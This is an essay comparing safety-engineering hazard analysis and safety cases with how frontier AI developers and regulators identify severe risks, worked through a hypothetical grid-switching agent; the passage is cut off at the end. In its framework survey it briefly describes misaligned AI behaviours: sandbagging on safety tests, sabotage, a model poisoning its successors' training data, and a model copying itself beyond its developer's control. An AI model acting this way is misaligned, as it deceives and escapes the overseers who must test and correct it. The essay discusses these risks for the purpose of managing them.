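# Identifying and Controlling Severe Risks from AI Systems, Compared with Hazard Analysis and Safety Cases

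## What risk identification, hazard analysis and safety cases are

Risk identification is the search for ways a product, industrial plant or software could do harm. Hazard analysis is the most structured part of that search. An engineer follows a set procedure to examine a design or operation and records each source of harm, its causes and the controls it needs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Nuclear, chemical and railway engineers have worked this way for decades. Since 2023, the companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time) have developed a parallel practice with its own documents and vocabulary. Both groups have to find out what could go wrong, decide how much risk to accept and show that their controls are good enough.

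### An invented example: the grid agent

A hypothetical example makes the terms easier to compare. An electricity grid operator uses an AI agent to propose switching orders. The agent is built on a frontier model that the operator rents from a developer. A switching order is an instruction to open or close specific circuit breakers in a set sequence, usually so that a crew can work on a line or power can flow around a fault.

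The agent proposes 10,000 orders a year. About one in 1,000, or ten a year, could cause a wide outage if the company carried it out. An automatic interlock first checks each order against fixed rules about which breakers may move and when, and blocks any order that breaks a rule. A human operator then reads each order that passes and releases or rejects it. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real grid or model.

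### Hazard, harm and risk

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, wrote *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, for the committees that draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

For the grid agent, a faulty switching order is a hazard. The harm is what follows when the power fails, such as the death of a patient whose ventilator stops at home. Between the two comes what Guide 51 calls a hazardous event, here the moment when the breakers move. (One method, STPA, reserves "hazard" for a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions.)

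Guide 51 also splits the probability of harm into parts: how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether the hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm. The split is useful because a control can act on any of these parts. A control is any measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm, and AI developers usually call it a mitigation or a safeguard. The interlock and the operator both stop the event. A hospital's backup generator lowers the risk by limiting the harm from an outage, although it prevents neither the faulty order nor the outage itself.

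Assessors use three further terms to specify which risk they mean. Inherent risk is the risk before any controls, which for the grid agent means about ten possible wide outages a year and whatever damage each would do. Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls, so it depends on how many of the ten get past both the interlock and the operator. Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to some baseline. If the company's engineers used to write the orders by hand and made equally dangerous mistakes equally often, the agent's marginal risk is zero, even though its inherent risk is still about ten possible outages a year.

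Marginal risk therefore depends heavily on the baseline. A developer that takes a rival's equally dangerous model as its baseline can report very little marginal risk while the danger to the public stays high. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues found in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) that OpenAI refers explicitly to marginal risk in its policy on severe risks, and that Microsoft appears to rely on it too.

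A second standard, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000, defines risk differently, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's, and the effect can be good or bad, so the possibility that the grid agent might cut maintenance costs by more than the company planned also counts as risk. The closest term to "hazard" in ISO 31000 is "risk source", an element that can give rise to risk alone or in combination with others. An out-of-date record of which lines are in service would be a risk source.

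ISO 31000 lists insurance among the ways to treat a risk. A grid company that insures itself against outage claims has treated part of its risk in that sense, but the insurance does not reduce the harm to people who lose power. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes its sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 for content, and it leaves out risk transfer, such as insurance, because transfer does not reduce harm. That seems the right choice for severe risks from AI, where most of the harm would fall on people outside the company that made the decision. ISO 31000 may change, since ISO has a third edition in committee draft.

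Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Calling a system safe is therefore a judgement about what risk people should accept. The guide advises drafters to avoid using "safe" or "safety" as an adjective where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers tend to take it as a promise that nothing can go wrong.

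### The order of work

Standards differ in how they divide the work, but Ziosi and colleagues find the same five steps in most of them. For the grid agent, the steps would be roughly as follows.

1. Scope and criteria. The company states what the agent is for and where the system ends. (Does it include the operator? The database of line outages?) It also sets an acceptance criterion, the rule for deciding whether a risk is low enough, before it has any results to defend.
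2. Identification. Engineers, operators and outside experts look for hazards and for the events that could follow from them, including misuse, such as an intruder who feeds the agent false data.
3. Analysis. The team estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and takes account of how well the existing controls work.
4. Evaluation. The team compares the estimate with the criterion. It may decide to do nothing more, to add controls or to go back for better information. It may even reconsider what it wanted the agent for.
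5. Mitigation. The company lowers the risk and then estimates what is left.

After the last step, the assessor returns to the third and, under Guide 51, repeats the cycle for each hazard until the risk is tolerable. ISO 31000 adds consultation, monitoring and record-keeping throughout the process.

The words "analysis" and "evaluation" cause confusion. In Guide 51, "risk analysis" includes the search for hazards, whereas in ISO 31000 that search is a separate, earlier step. "Risk evaluation" means comparing the risk with the criterion, but an AI developer's "model evaluation" is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. As Ziosi and colleagues point out in their 2025 comparison, such a test is part of risk analysis. A model can therefore go through hundreds of model evaluations before anyone has done a risk evaluation.

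The documents differ more than the steps do. Safety engineers keep a hazard log, a running record of the hazards they need to control, and often link it to a list of who must do what about each hazard. They use the log in preparing the safety case. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, describes a nuclear site's safety case as a set of documents with a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. The main purpose of the safety case is to give the people who run the plant the information they need to run it safely, and persuading the regulator is secondary.

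An AI developer begins with a safety framework, a published policy that covers all its frontier models. The framework lists the severe risks the company will assess and the capability thresholds, or levels of model ability, at which it will assess further or strengthen its controls. For a particular model, the developer may then write a model report (the term in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI) or a risk report, which gives the test results, the controls and the reasons for its decision. A framework states how a company intends to behave, so it cannot by itself establish whether the model on sale today is acceptably safe, as a safety case must.

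Frameworks also tend to skip most of the second step. Ziosi and colleagues compared five of them with the international standards and found that they usually start from a fixed list of catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, whereas the standards call for a search for risks. Meta went further than most, using threat modelling and expert workshops to look for new risks. A fixed list saves time and concentrates effort on the worst outcomes. But it probably wouldn't include a faulty switching order that nobody intended, so the grid company would have to find that hazard itself.

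### From nuclear licences to AI models

The safety case comes from British nuclear regulation. A 1957 fire in one of the plutonium-production piles at Windscale led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the early legislation, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to that year. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) explains that the Act requires every nuclear plant to hold a licence, and that a standard condition of the licence requires an adequate safety case.

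Safety cases reflect the view that companies should work out their own precautions. Some British safety law instead prescribed exact precautions. Under regulations of 1965, nobody could use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had tested every safety device on it. A goal-setting law states the required result and leaves the method to the company, which must then show in a safety case that its method is good enough. An independent regulator challenges the company's argument and can forbid the activity if the argument fails.

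Accidents did much to spread safety cases to other industries. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough killed 28 people on the site, and the Seveso disaster in Italy happened two years later. A European directive followed, and from 1984 British rules required chemical manufacturers to write safety reports, which are essentially safety cases. After 167 men died on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed safety cases for offshore oil and gas. The railways also adopted them. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of six industries, reports that the Ministry of Defence made them part of its procurement standard in 1996.

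Safety cases are widely used, but it is hard to say whether they prevent accidents. Wilkinson thinks the main benefit comes from the work of preparing the case, and gives the example of an offshore platform from the 1970s. While writing the safety case, its operator discovered long stretches of pressure-relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on changes.

A system can have a safety case and still be unsafe. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, called the safety case "paper safety". In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalls that the RAF engineers and crews who worked with the aircraft had no part in writing it, and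 that it left 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, without proper closure or mitigation.

These are single cases, and Sujan and colleagues found little systematic evidence either way. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. The inquiry recommended that the ministry keep them, write them in-house and rename them "risk cases", so that authors would try to manage risk instead of assuming that the system is safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered risk cases but rejected them.

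Anthropic published the first safety framework from an AI developer, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Governments and companies endorsed such frameworks in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In separate papers that year, Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. proposed safety cases for AI, and both justified the proposal by the record of safety cases in safety-critical industries. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their frameworks.

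Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, doubt that AI safety cases have borrowed much from that field beyond the name. In their account, AI developers typically argue shortly before release that they have looked for dangerous behaviour and not found it. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the test in which they fire birds into it is one step among many. The criticism is fair where a safety case rests on tests alone. But AI developers can only partly follow the engine makers' approach, because they know far less about what each design decision will do.

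### Why general-purpose models fit the methods badly

The Guide 51 procedure starts with a product's likely users, its intended use and the misuse a supplier could reasonably foresee. A frontier model has no single intended use. Customers use it to write software, draft contracts and, in the invented case, switch power lines, and what it can do depends partly on the prompts and tools each customer supplies. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature and report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The AI-specific risk standards are little help because their drafters mostly had narrow systems in mind.

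A developer can recover some of the missing context. It knows how its own staff use a model, and it can learn about outside uses through contracts and post-release monitoring. The grid company has much more of this context because it knows exactly what its agent is for.

That advantage does not extend to the inside of the model. An engineer analysing the interlock can examine each sensor and relay, ask how it could fail and trace the effect on the breakers. A frontier model has no comparable set of designed components. Its behaviour arises from a vast number of numerical parameters adjusted during training, and no designer assigned any of them a function. Mathematically proving that the software behaves as specified is unlikely to solve this problem. Feakins and colleagues expect such proofs to be difficult for general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long doubted how practical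 they are even for simpler software. They do expect other techniques to transfer, including hazard logs and structured arguments.

There is also little accident history to learn from. Chemical and offshore engineers learned much of what they know from disasters. Frontier models have been in wide use for only a few years, and each new version can fail in ways that the last one did not. The grid company may have decades of outage records, but those describe orders that people wrote. The example's figure of ten dangerous orders a year is an assumption. A real company would have to measure it, and the developer might well replace the model before the first year's count was complete.

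## Listing the severe risks an AI system could pose

Legislators, an industry body and the developers themselves all influence which severe risks a developer lists for examination. Their choices matter because the developer then writes tests, sets thresholds and builds safeguards for the listed risks, and gives others much less attention.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models because of what it calls systemic risk. Following a voluntary code is one way to meet those duties, and the part of the code on severe risks is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Independent experts led the drafting over nine months and took comments from developers and civil society. The experts assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to deal with systemic risk.

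A company that signs the Code must always examine four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.** The model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
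- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Measure 2.1 of the Code also requires the company to look for other risks. The company first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power. The company must consider what it knows about this model and similar ones, including incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees such models. It also gathers information that is not specific to one model, such as from forecasts, expert panels or interviews with people whom AI might affect.

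Next, the company checks each candidate risk for the three essential features of a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the businesses and people who use the model. Other features strengthen the case that a risk is systemic, such as harm that happens quickly, tends to set off further harms or is hard to reverse.

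The company also considers where the risk could come from. The Code lists 14 capabilities, such as long-range planning and controlling physical systems, and 10 propensities, or tendencies, such as unreliable performance. A further 13 sources concern the model's circumstances, including its access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of users.

The grid agent has several of these sources of risk. It can influence critical infrastructure, it sometimes makes mistakes, and one person reviews its orders. Still, the model's developer could leave faulty switching orders off its list of systemic risks, because a much weaker model could make the same mistake. That decision would be harder to defend if dozens of grid companies relied on the same model, since one flaw could then cause outages in many places. The developer decides this itself and reports on its process to the AI Office.

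Measure 2.2 of the Code requires scenarios of how the harm might come about for every risk on the final list, though their number and level of detail need only be "appropriate". In one possible scenario for the grid agent, a storm knocks out a line, but the outage database still shows it in service. The agent proposes disconnecting a neighbouring line so that a crew can work on it. The order breaks none of the interlock's rules, and the operator, who sees the same database, releases it. The remaining lines overload and a whole region loses power.

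With a scenario this specific, testers know which situation to recreate. For deliberate misuse, they also know how capable an attacker they need to imitate, because the Code requires them to draw out at least as much of a model's ability as the attackers in the scenario could. The company later uses the same scenarios when it models each risk in detail.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

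California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or engaging, without meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it.

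An outage caused by an honest mistake by the grid agent would therefore probably fall outside the definition, however many people died. The single-incident rule also excludes accumulated harm. If twenty outages each killed three people, 60 people would die, but no single outage would meet the threshold.

A numerical threshold in the law makes disputes easier to settle after an event, but it doesn't help the developer much beforehand, when they have to judge whether a model could plausibly contribute to harm on that scale.

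### The industry's shared method

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how they decide which risks belong in a safety framework. The Forum looks for four features:

- The model increases the danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already allow.
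- The harm could be severe and large in scale, for example tens of billions of dollars in damage.
- A credible pathway leads to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could be immediate or irreversible.

The Forum thus considers marginal risk when choosing what to list, whereas engineers who follow Guide 51 identify a hazard before they estimate its risk. A developer using the Forum's test could leave out a hazard because existing tools are just as dangerous. By the same reasoning, the grid company would not list the faulty switching order if its engineers had been just as error-prone, and nobody would look for a way to prevent it.

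The Forum's members identify candidate risks through threat modelling, which they adapted from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts ask who might use a model to do harm and trace the steps that person would have to take. They can start with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work back to how a model could help cause it. Or they can start with something the model can do and ask what harm it might lead to. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches. Specialists then study the most worrying pathways using forecasts, workshops, tabletop exercises and the history of similar technologies.

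The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the method for cyberattacks in more detail. For an attacker who wants to black out a region through the grid agent, the method would work roughly as follows.

1. The analyst states the assumptions: the attacker's skill, money and existing access, and which weaknesses the analysis covers.
2. The analyst lays out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps the attacker must complete. Here the attacker has to enter the company's network, alter the outage database so that the agent proposes a dangerous order, and get that order past the interlock and the operator. Public catalogues of known techniques, such as MITRE ATT&CK, help the analyst avoid missing a step.
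3. The analyst looks for bottlenecks, the steps that defeat most attackers and where help from an AI model would make the most difference.
4. The developer links those steps to tests of its model, so that a test result says something about the attack.
5. The analyst revises the threat model as attackers change their methods.

This procedure only identifies risks that involve an adversary, so it would miss the storm scenario, in which everyone involved is trying to keep the power on. The Forum acknowledges that AI frameworks focus on misuse more than frameworks in other sectors do, and that aviation risk management deals mainly with unintentional failures.

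Developers also tend to focus on a particular kind of adversary. The Forum found that cyber thresholds mostly concern help for people with little skill and generally do not address skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm. Such groups already use the models. In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026*, Anthropic describes disrupting cyber operations that used its Claude models, including some by suspected state-sponsored groups.

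### How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic choose

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit test. OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention, as a "Tracked Category", if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
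3. **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. **Net new.** Without frontier AI, the same actor could not cause the harm on the same scale or at the same cost using existing tools, such as those available in 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

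The three categories that qualify are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, reviews and approves the threat model for each.

The 2021 baseline is sensible because a risk stays on the list even if a rival releases a dangerous model. The measurability criterion is harder to defend, since being unable to test for a risk does not make it smaller. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list, "Research Categories", of risks that do not yet qualify but for which it develops threat models and tests. That list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, though OpenAI says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also includes sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use.

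Google gives less detail about how it chooses which risks to list. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google says it considers a wide range of risks in light of its models' capabilities, propensities and affordances, its internal lists of risks and outside research, then judges which could be severe. It lists four domains: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain for automated AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). Google has written scenarios for each and continues to look for other domains, but it publishes no criteria like OpenAI's that an outsider could use to check why a risk is missing.

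Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a minimum list of four threat models: known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report, which must state its criteria for choosing threat models.

The first of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, gives three reasons for making sabotage by AI models a priority. The potential harm is close to that of the worst risks the company considers. Sabotage becomes plausible once models can do roughly what Anthropic's human researchers do. Working on it also gives the company early practice with problems it expects to face later. This last reason concerns what Anthropic can learn, so it could lead the company to put sabotage ahead of a more likely or more harmful risk.

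### Where the lists differ

The lists agree most on biological and chemical weapons and least on harmful manipulation.

| Source | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control or misalignment | Automated AI research | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Code of Practice | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Within loss of control | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum, areas of consensus | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Within autonomous behaviour | No |
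| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical; others under research | Yes | Under research | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Within loss of control | Yes, "exploratory" |
| Google | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological | No | Yes | Yes | No |

OpenAI appears twice because it keeps two lists. It tracked persuasion under its Preparedness Framework until it removed the category in April 2025. The company argued that many of the problems need solutions across society and that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

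OpenAI listed manipulation again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet Californian and European requirements. The document has the same four risk categories as the Code and sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

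The argument about severity is partly convincing, because an influence campaign spreads its effects over many people and months and so may never cause the sudden mass harm that OpenAI's criteria require. But the need for solutions outside the company is a weak reason to leave a risk off a list. A grid company doesn't control a hospital's backup generator, but it should still list the danger to patients in an outage.

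Anthropic's omission of cyberattacks is more surprising. On 13 February 2026 the Forum reported that every member's framework identified advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and quoted a cyber threshold from Anthropic. Eleven days later Anthropic brought in version 3 of its policy, whose four threat models do not include cyberattacks. Yet the rules Anthropic proposed for other frontier developers list offensive cyber operations among the risks to prioritise.

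A likely explanation is that Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It covers legal definitions such as SB 53's in separate documents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough but thinks that Anthropic has to deal with them in practice.

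Two companies that list the same risk may define it differently. Meta's cyber thresholds, as the Forum quotes them, include widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Amazon's cyber threshold covers AI assistance in finding and exploiting new software vulnerabilities.

### Searching for risks that nobody has listed

An open search starts without a fixed set of categories. The Code requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour as well as known dangers. The Forum reports that some developers also study how people use their released models and consult experts from fields outside the current list.

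A team can start with a risk repository, which is a collection of risks that researchers have already described. The AI Risk Repository, which researchers at MIT launched in 2024, began with 777 risks from 43 earlier lists. A repository can help a team check whether it has missed an obvious risk. But popular worries appear many times under different names, and the number of entries for a risk reflects how often people have written about it, not how likely or severe it is. Repositories also omit dangers that no one has written about.

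Incident databases record things that have gone wrong. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports, so it overrepresents events that are dramatic, public and easy to connect with AI. If the grid company's interlock blocks a dangerous order, journalists won't hear of it. The company's engineers should still record it, because the same mistake might get past the interlock in different circumstances.

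Developers can see misuse that never reaches the news, but their records have biases too. In 2026 Anthropic analysed 832 cases of malicious cyber activity from accounts it had banned. It included only cases with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques, which left out some of the accounts it banned in that period. Attackers who hid their methods well, or whom Anthropic never caught, are probably underrepresented. The cases can therefore show that a technique is in use, but not how common it is among all attackers.

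Outside reviewers can find gaps that the developer missed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR found that the report's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

Gaps matter most when a developer treats its list as complete. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that the risk from misaligned models is low, relying partly on a claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. The company considers eight pathways, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company's control. Mowshowitz finds the list useful but rejects using it to infer that the risk is low. Anthropic knew about these eight pathways and prepared for them, so its success in blocking them is poor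 evidence that it would block one it did not expect.

A threat model can also leave out risks if its scope is too narrow. The February report included innocent mistakes in very high-stakes situations. According to Mowshowitz, the August version explicitly excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. He thinks this is too narrow and points to recent failures at OpenAI that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, where much of the harm was incidental. The grid agent's ten dangerous orders a year are honest mistakes.

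### What a model can do and where it works

The Code's sources of risk include access, oversight and the setting in which people use a model, but most entries on the companies' lists describe what the model can do. Google, for example, traces the main paths to severe harm and sets its thresholds at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. A path may also depend on a careless operator or an unprotected database, but the threshold includes neither. The Code encourages this focus on capabilities by requiring companies to define their risk tiers in terms of them.

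A practical reason for this is that developers can test a model's capabilities before release but may know little about where customers will use it. The Forum argues that capability thresholds are easier to measure than risk itself and indicate risk better than the amount of computing power used in training.

The companies do take some account of access and setting. OpenAI reassesses an existing model if a significant change in deployment makes earlier safety reports no longer applicable. Examples of such changes include letting customers retrain the model or publishing its weights (its numerical parameters). Google considers affordances (what a model's access and setting allow it to do) when it identifies risks, and tests models with added tools that make them more capable.

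Anthropic goes furthest on this point by setting thresholds for "capability or usage". Its threat model for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so the same model could be covered in one job but not in another. The company expects this threat model to apply first inside AI companies and perhaps later in government and other high-stakes settings. The harm in question is sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. A regional power outage would rarely do that, so a system used in a grid control room would probably not qualify.

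Suppose the grid company decides that operators are too busy at night and lets the agent's routine orders go straight from the interlock to the breakers. The risk of an outage goes up, even though the model and the developer's test results have not changed. The developer may never hear about the new arrangement.

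## Analysing hazards by parts and deviations

A developer's list of severe risks has to cover many possible uses of a model, whereas in hazard analysis a team goes through one particular system piece by piece. Engineers have several standard techniques for this. Each begins with a description of the system and ends with a worksheet or diagram that others can check.

As in threat modelling, a team can work forward from a cause to look for harms nobody has considered, or backward from a known harm to look for new causes.

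| Technique | Starting point | Direction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZID | An early plan or design | Mostly forward | Rough list of hazards |
| SWIFT | "What if?" questions | Mostly forward | List of risks and controls |
| HAZOP | A deviation from what should happen | Both | Worksheet |
| FMEA | One way a part or step can fail | Mostly forward | Worksheet, usually with scores |
| Fishbone diagram | An unwanted event | Backward | Causes grouped by category |
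| Fault tree | An unwanted event | Backward | Logic diagram, often with probabilities |
| Event tree | An event that starts the trouble | Forward | Branching diagram of outcomes |
| Bow-tie diagram | A central unwanted event | Both | Causes, consequences and controls |

### Structured brainstorming

HAZID (hazard identification) is a workshop that a team usually holds early in a project. People who know the equipment and the work suggest hazards. For each hazard, they note its possible causes and consequences, and which controls they have or want. The result is a rough list for later analysis.

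SWIFT, the structured what-if technique, gives the team more guidance by having a facilitator combine the question "what if?" with guidewords such as "timing" or "amount". For the grid agent, "timing" might lead the team to ask what would happen if an order was safe when the agent wrote it but dangerous when the operator released it twenty minutes later, for example because another line had failed. The team would then check whether old orders expire.

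*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes SWIFT as taking relatively little time. Its results depend heavily on who takes part. For example, a team without a control-room operator might not know that orders sometimes wait twenty minutes.

### HAZOP

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is more systematic. The team divides the process into elements and writes down the design intent of each, which is how it should work normally. It then applies a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "less", to every element. Each combination that makes sense is a deviation, and the team records its possible causes, its consequences and any existing controls.

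The intent of the element "switching order" might be to open exactly the breakers that isolate the line a crew will work on. Applying three guidewords to this intent gives the following rows.

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The agent proposes no order | The connection to the developer's model is down | A damaged line stays live while the crew waits | Engineers write the order by hand |
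| More | The order opens more breakers than the job needs | Two lines have similar names | A healthy line goes out of service, others overload and a region loses power | Interlock and operator |
| Less | The order leaves one breaker closed | The network diagram omits a new connection | The line is still live when the crew starts work | The crew tests the line for voltage |

So far, the example has covered only orders that could cause a wide outage. The harm in the "less" row is the electrocution of a crew member, which a team that began with outages could easily miss. The interlock might also fail to prevent it, because its rules concern which breakers may move, and this breaker does not move.

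### Failure mode and effects analysis

A failure mode is a specific way something can fail. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the parts of a system or the steps of a process and asks how each could fail, why, and with what effect.

Sources disagree about whether the method works forward or backward. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as forward, and *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes it as bottom-up, but Ziosi and colleagues group it with the backward techniques. "Forward" seems the better label because the team starts with the failure of one part and works out the effects, although it also looks back for causes.

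Teams usually score each failure to decide what to fix first. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the hospital version, in which the team scores each failure for severity, probability and detectability, usually from 1 to 10. A high detectability score means the failure is hard to notice. The team multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and deals with the highest numbers first. Two rows for the grid agent could look like this.

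| Failure | Effect | Severity | Probability | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order includes a needless extra step | The crew waits a few more minutes | 2 | 9 | 8 | 144 |
| After a storm, the order disconnects a line the region depends on | Wide outage, possible deaths | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |

The two products are equal, so the company would give a short delay and a regional blackout the same priority. The scores only rank failures. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. Shebl and colleagues call the multiplication mathematically flawed.

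The ranking is also unstable. If the team raises both severity scores by one point, the product rises to 216 for the delay but only to 160 for the blackout, so the delay now comes first.

Hospitals have found a practical solution to this problem. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 hazard analyses, three quarters of which used FMEA. Many teams treated a failure as high-risk if either its product or its severity passed a cut-off, such as a product above 100 or a severity above 8. In Nishioka's 2022 analysis of an MRI-guided treatment system, 18 of the 49 high-risk failures qualified on severity alone. Under such a rule, the blackout would stay on the grid company's list however unlikely the team thought it was.

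A severity cut-off does not help with failures the team never lists. Shebl and colleagues asked two hospital teams to analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. Nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of types the teams had not identified, and seven of those nine were missed doses. The HAZOP guideword "no" might well have prompted someone to think of missed doses.

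The teams mapped the process well, and a researcher who observed staff on the wards recorded the same main steps. Although twenty-two incidents is a small sample and staff do not report every incident, the study is good evidence that experienced people can overlook a common failure.

### Fishbone diagrams and fault trees

To draw a fishbone diagram, a team writes an unwanted event at the head of the fish and draws a bone along the spine for each category of cause. Common categories include equipment, people, methods, environment and management. Within each category, the team keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful.

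For the grid agent, the head could be "a dangerous order reaches the breakers". Under "people", the team asks why the operator released the order. One answer is that forty orders arrived that night. The team then asks why there were so many, and finds that planners schedule maintenance for the hours when demand is lowest. This suggests spreading the maintenance over more nights, a control that nobody would find by studying the software.

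Unlike a fishbone diagram, a fault tree shows which causes must occur together. Engineers put the unwanted event at the top and connect it to its causes through logic gates. An AND gate means that every cause below it must occur for the event to happen, while an OR gate means that any one cause is enough.

In the grid agent's tree, the top event is "an order from the agent causes a wide outage". An AND gate below it has three inputs: the agent proposes a dangerous order, the interlock misses it, and the operator misses it. Each input can have its own causes. For example, the interlock might miss the order because no rule covers the case OR because a sensor reports the wrong breaker position.

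Suppose that the interlock misses 1 dangerous order in 20, and that the operator misses 1 in 10 of those that get through. With ten dangerous orders a year, and if the misses are independent, the expected number of wide outages is:

10 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 0.05 a year

That is one outage every 20 years. This estimated frequency would be too low if a single problem, such as an out-of-date database, tended to defeat both checks.

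Engineers also use the tree to find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event. Touzet and colleagues recommend prioritising these sets for estimation and control because they are the most direct routes to failure. At this level of detail, the grid agent has one minimal cut set, containing all three inputs. If the company removed the operator's check, the other two failures would be enough to cause an outage, and the expected number of outages would rise to 0.5 a year.

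### Event trees and bow-tie diagrams

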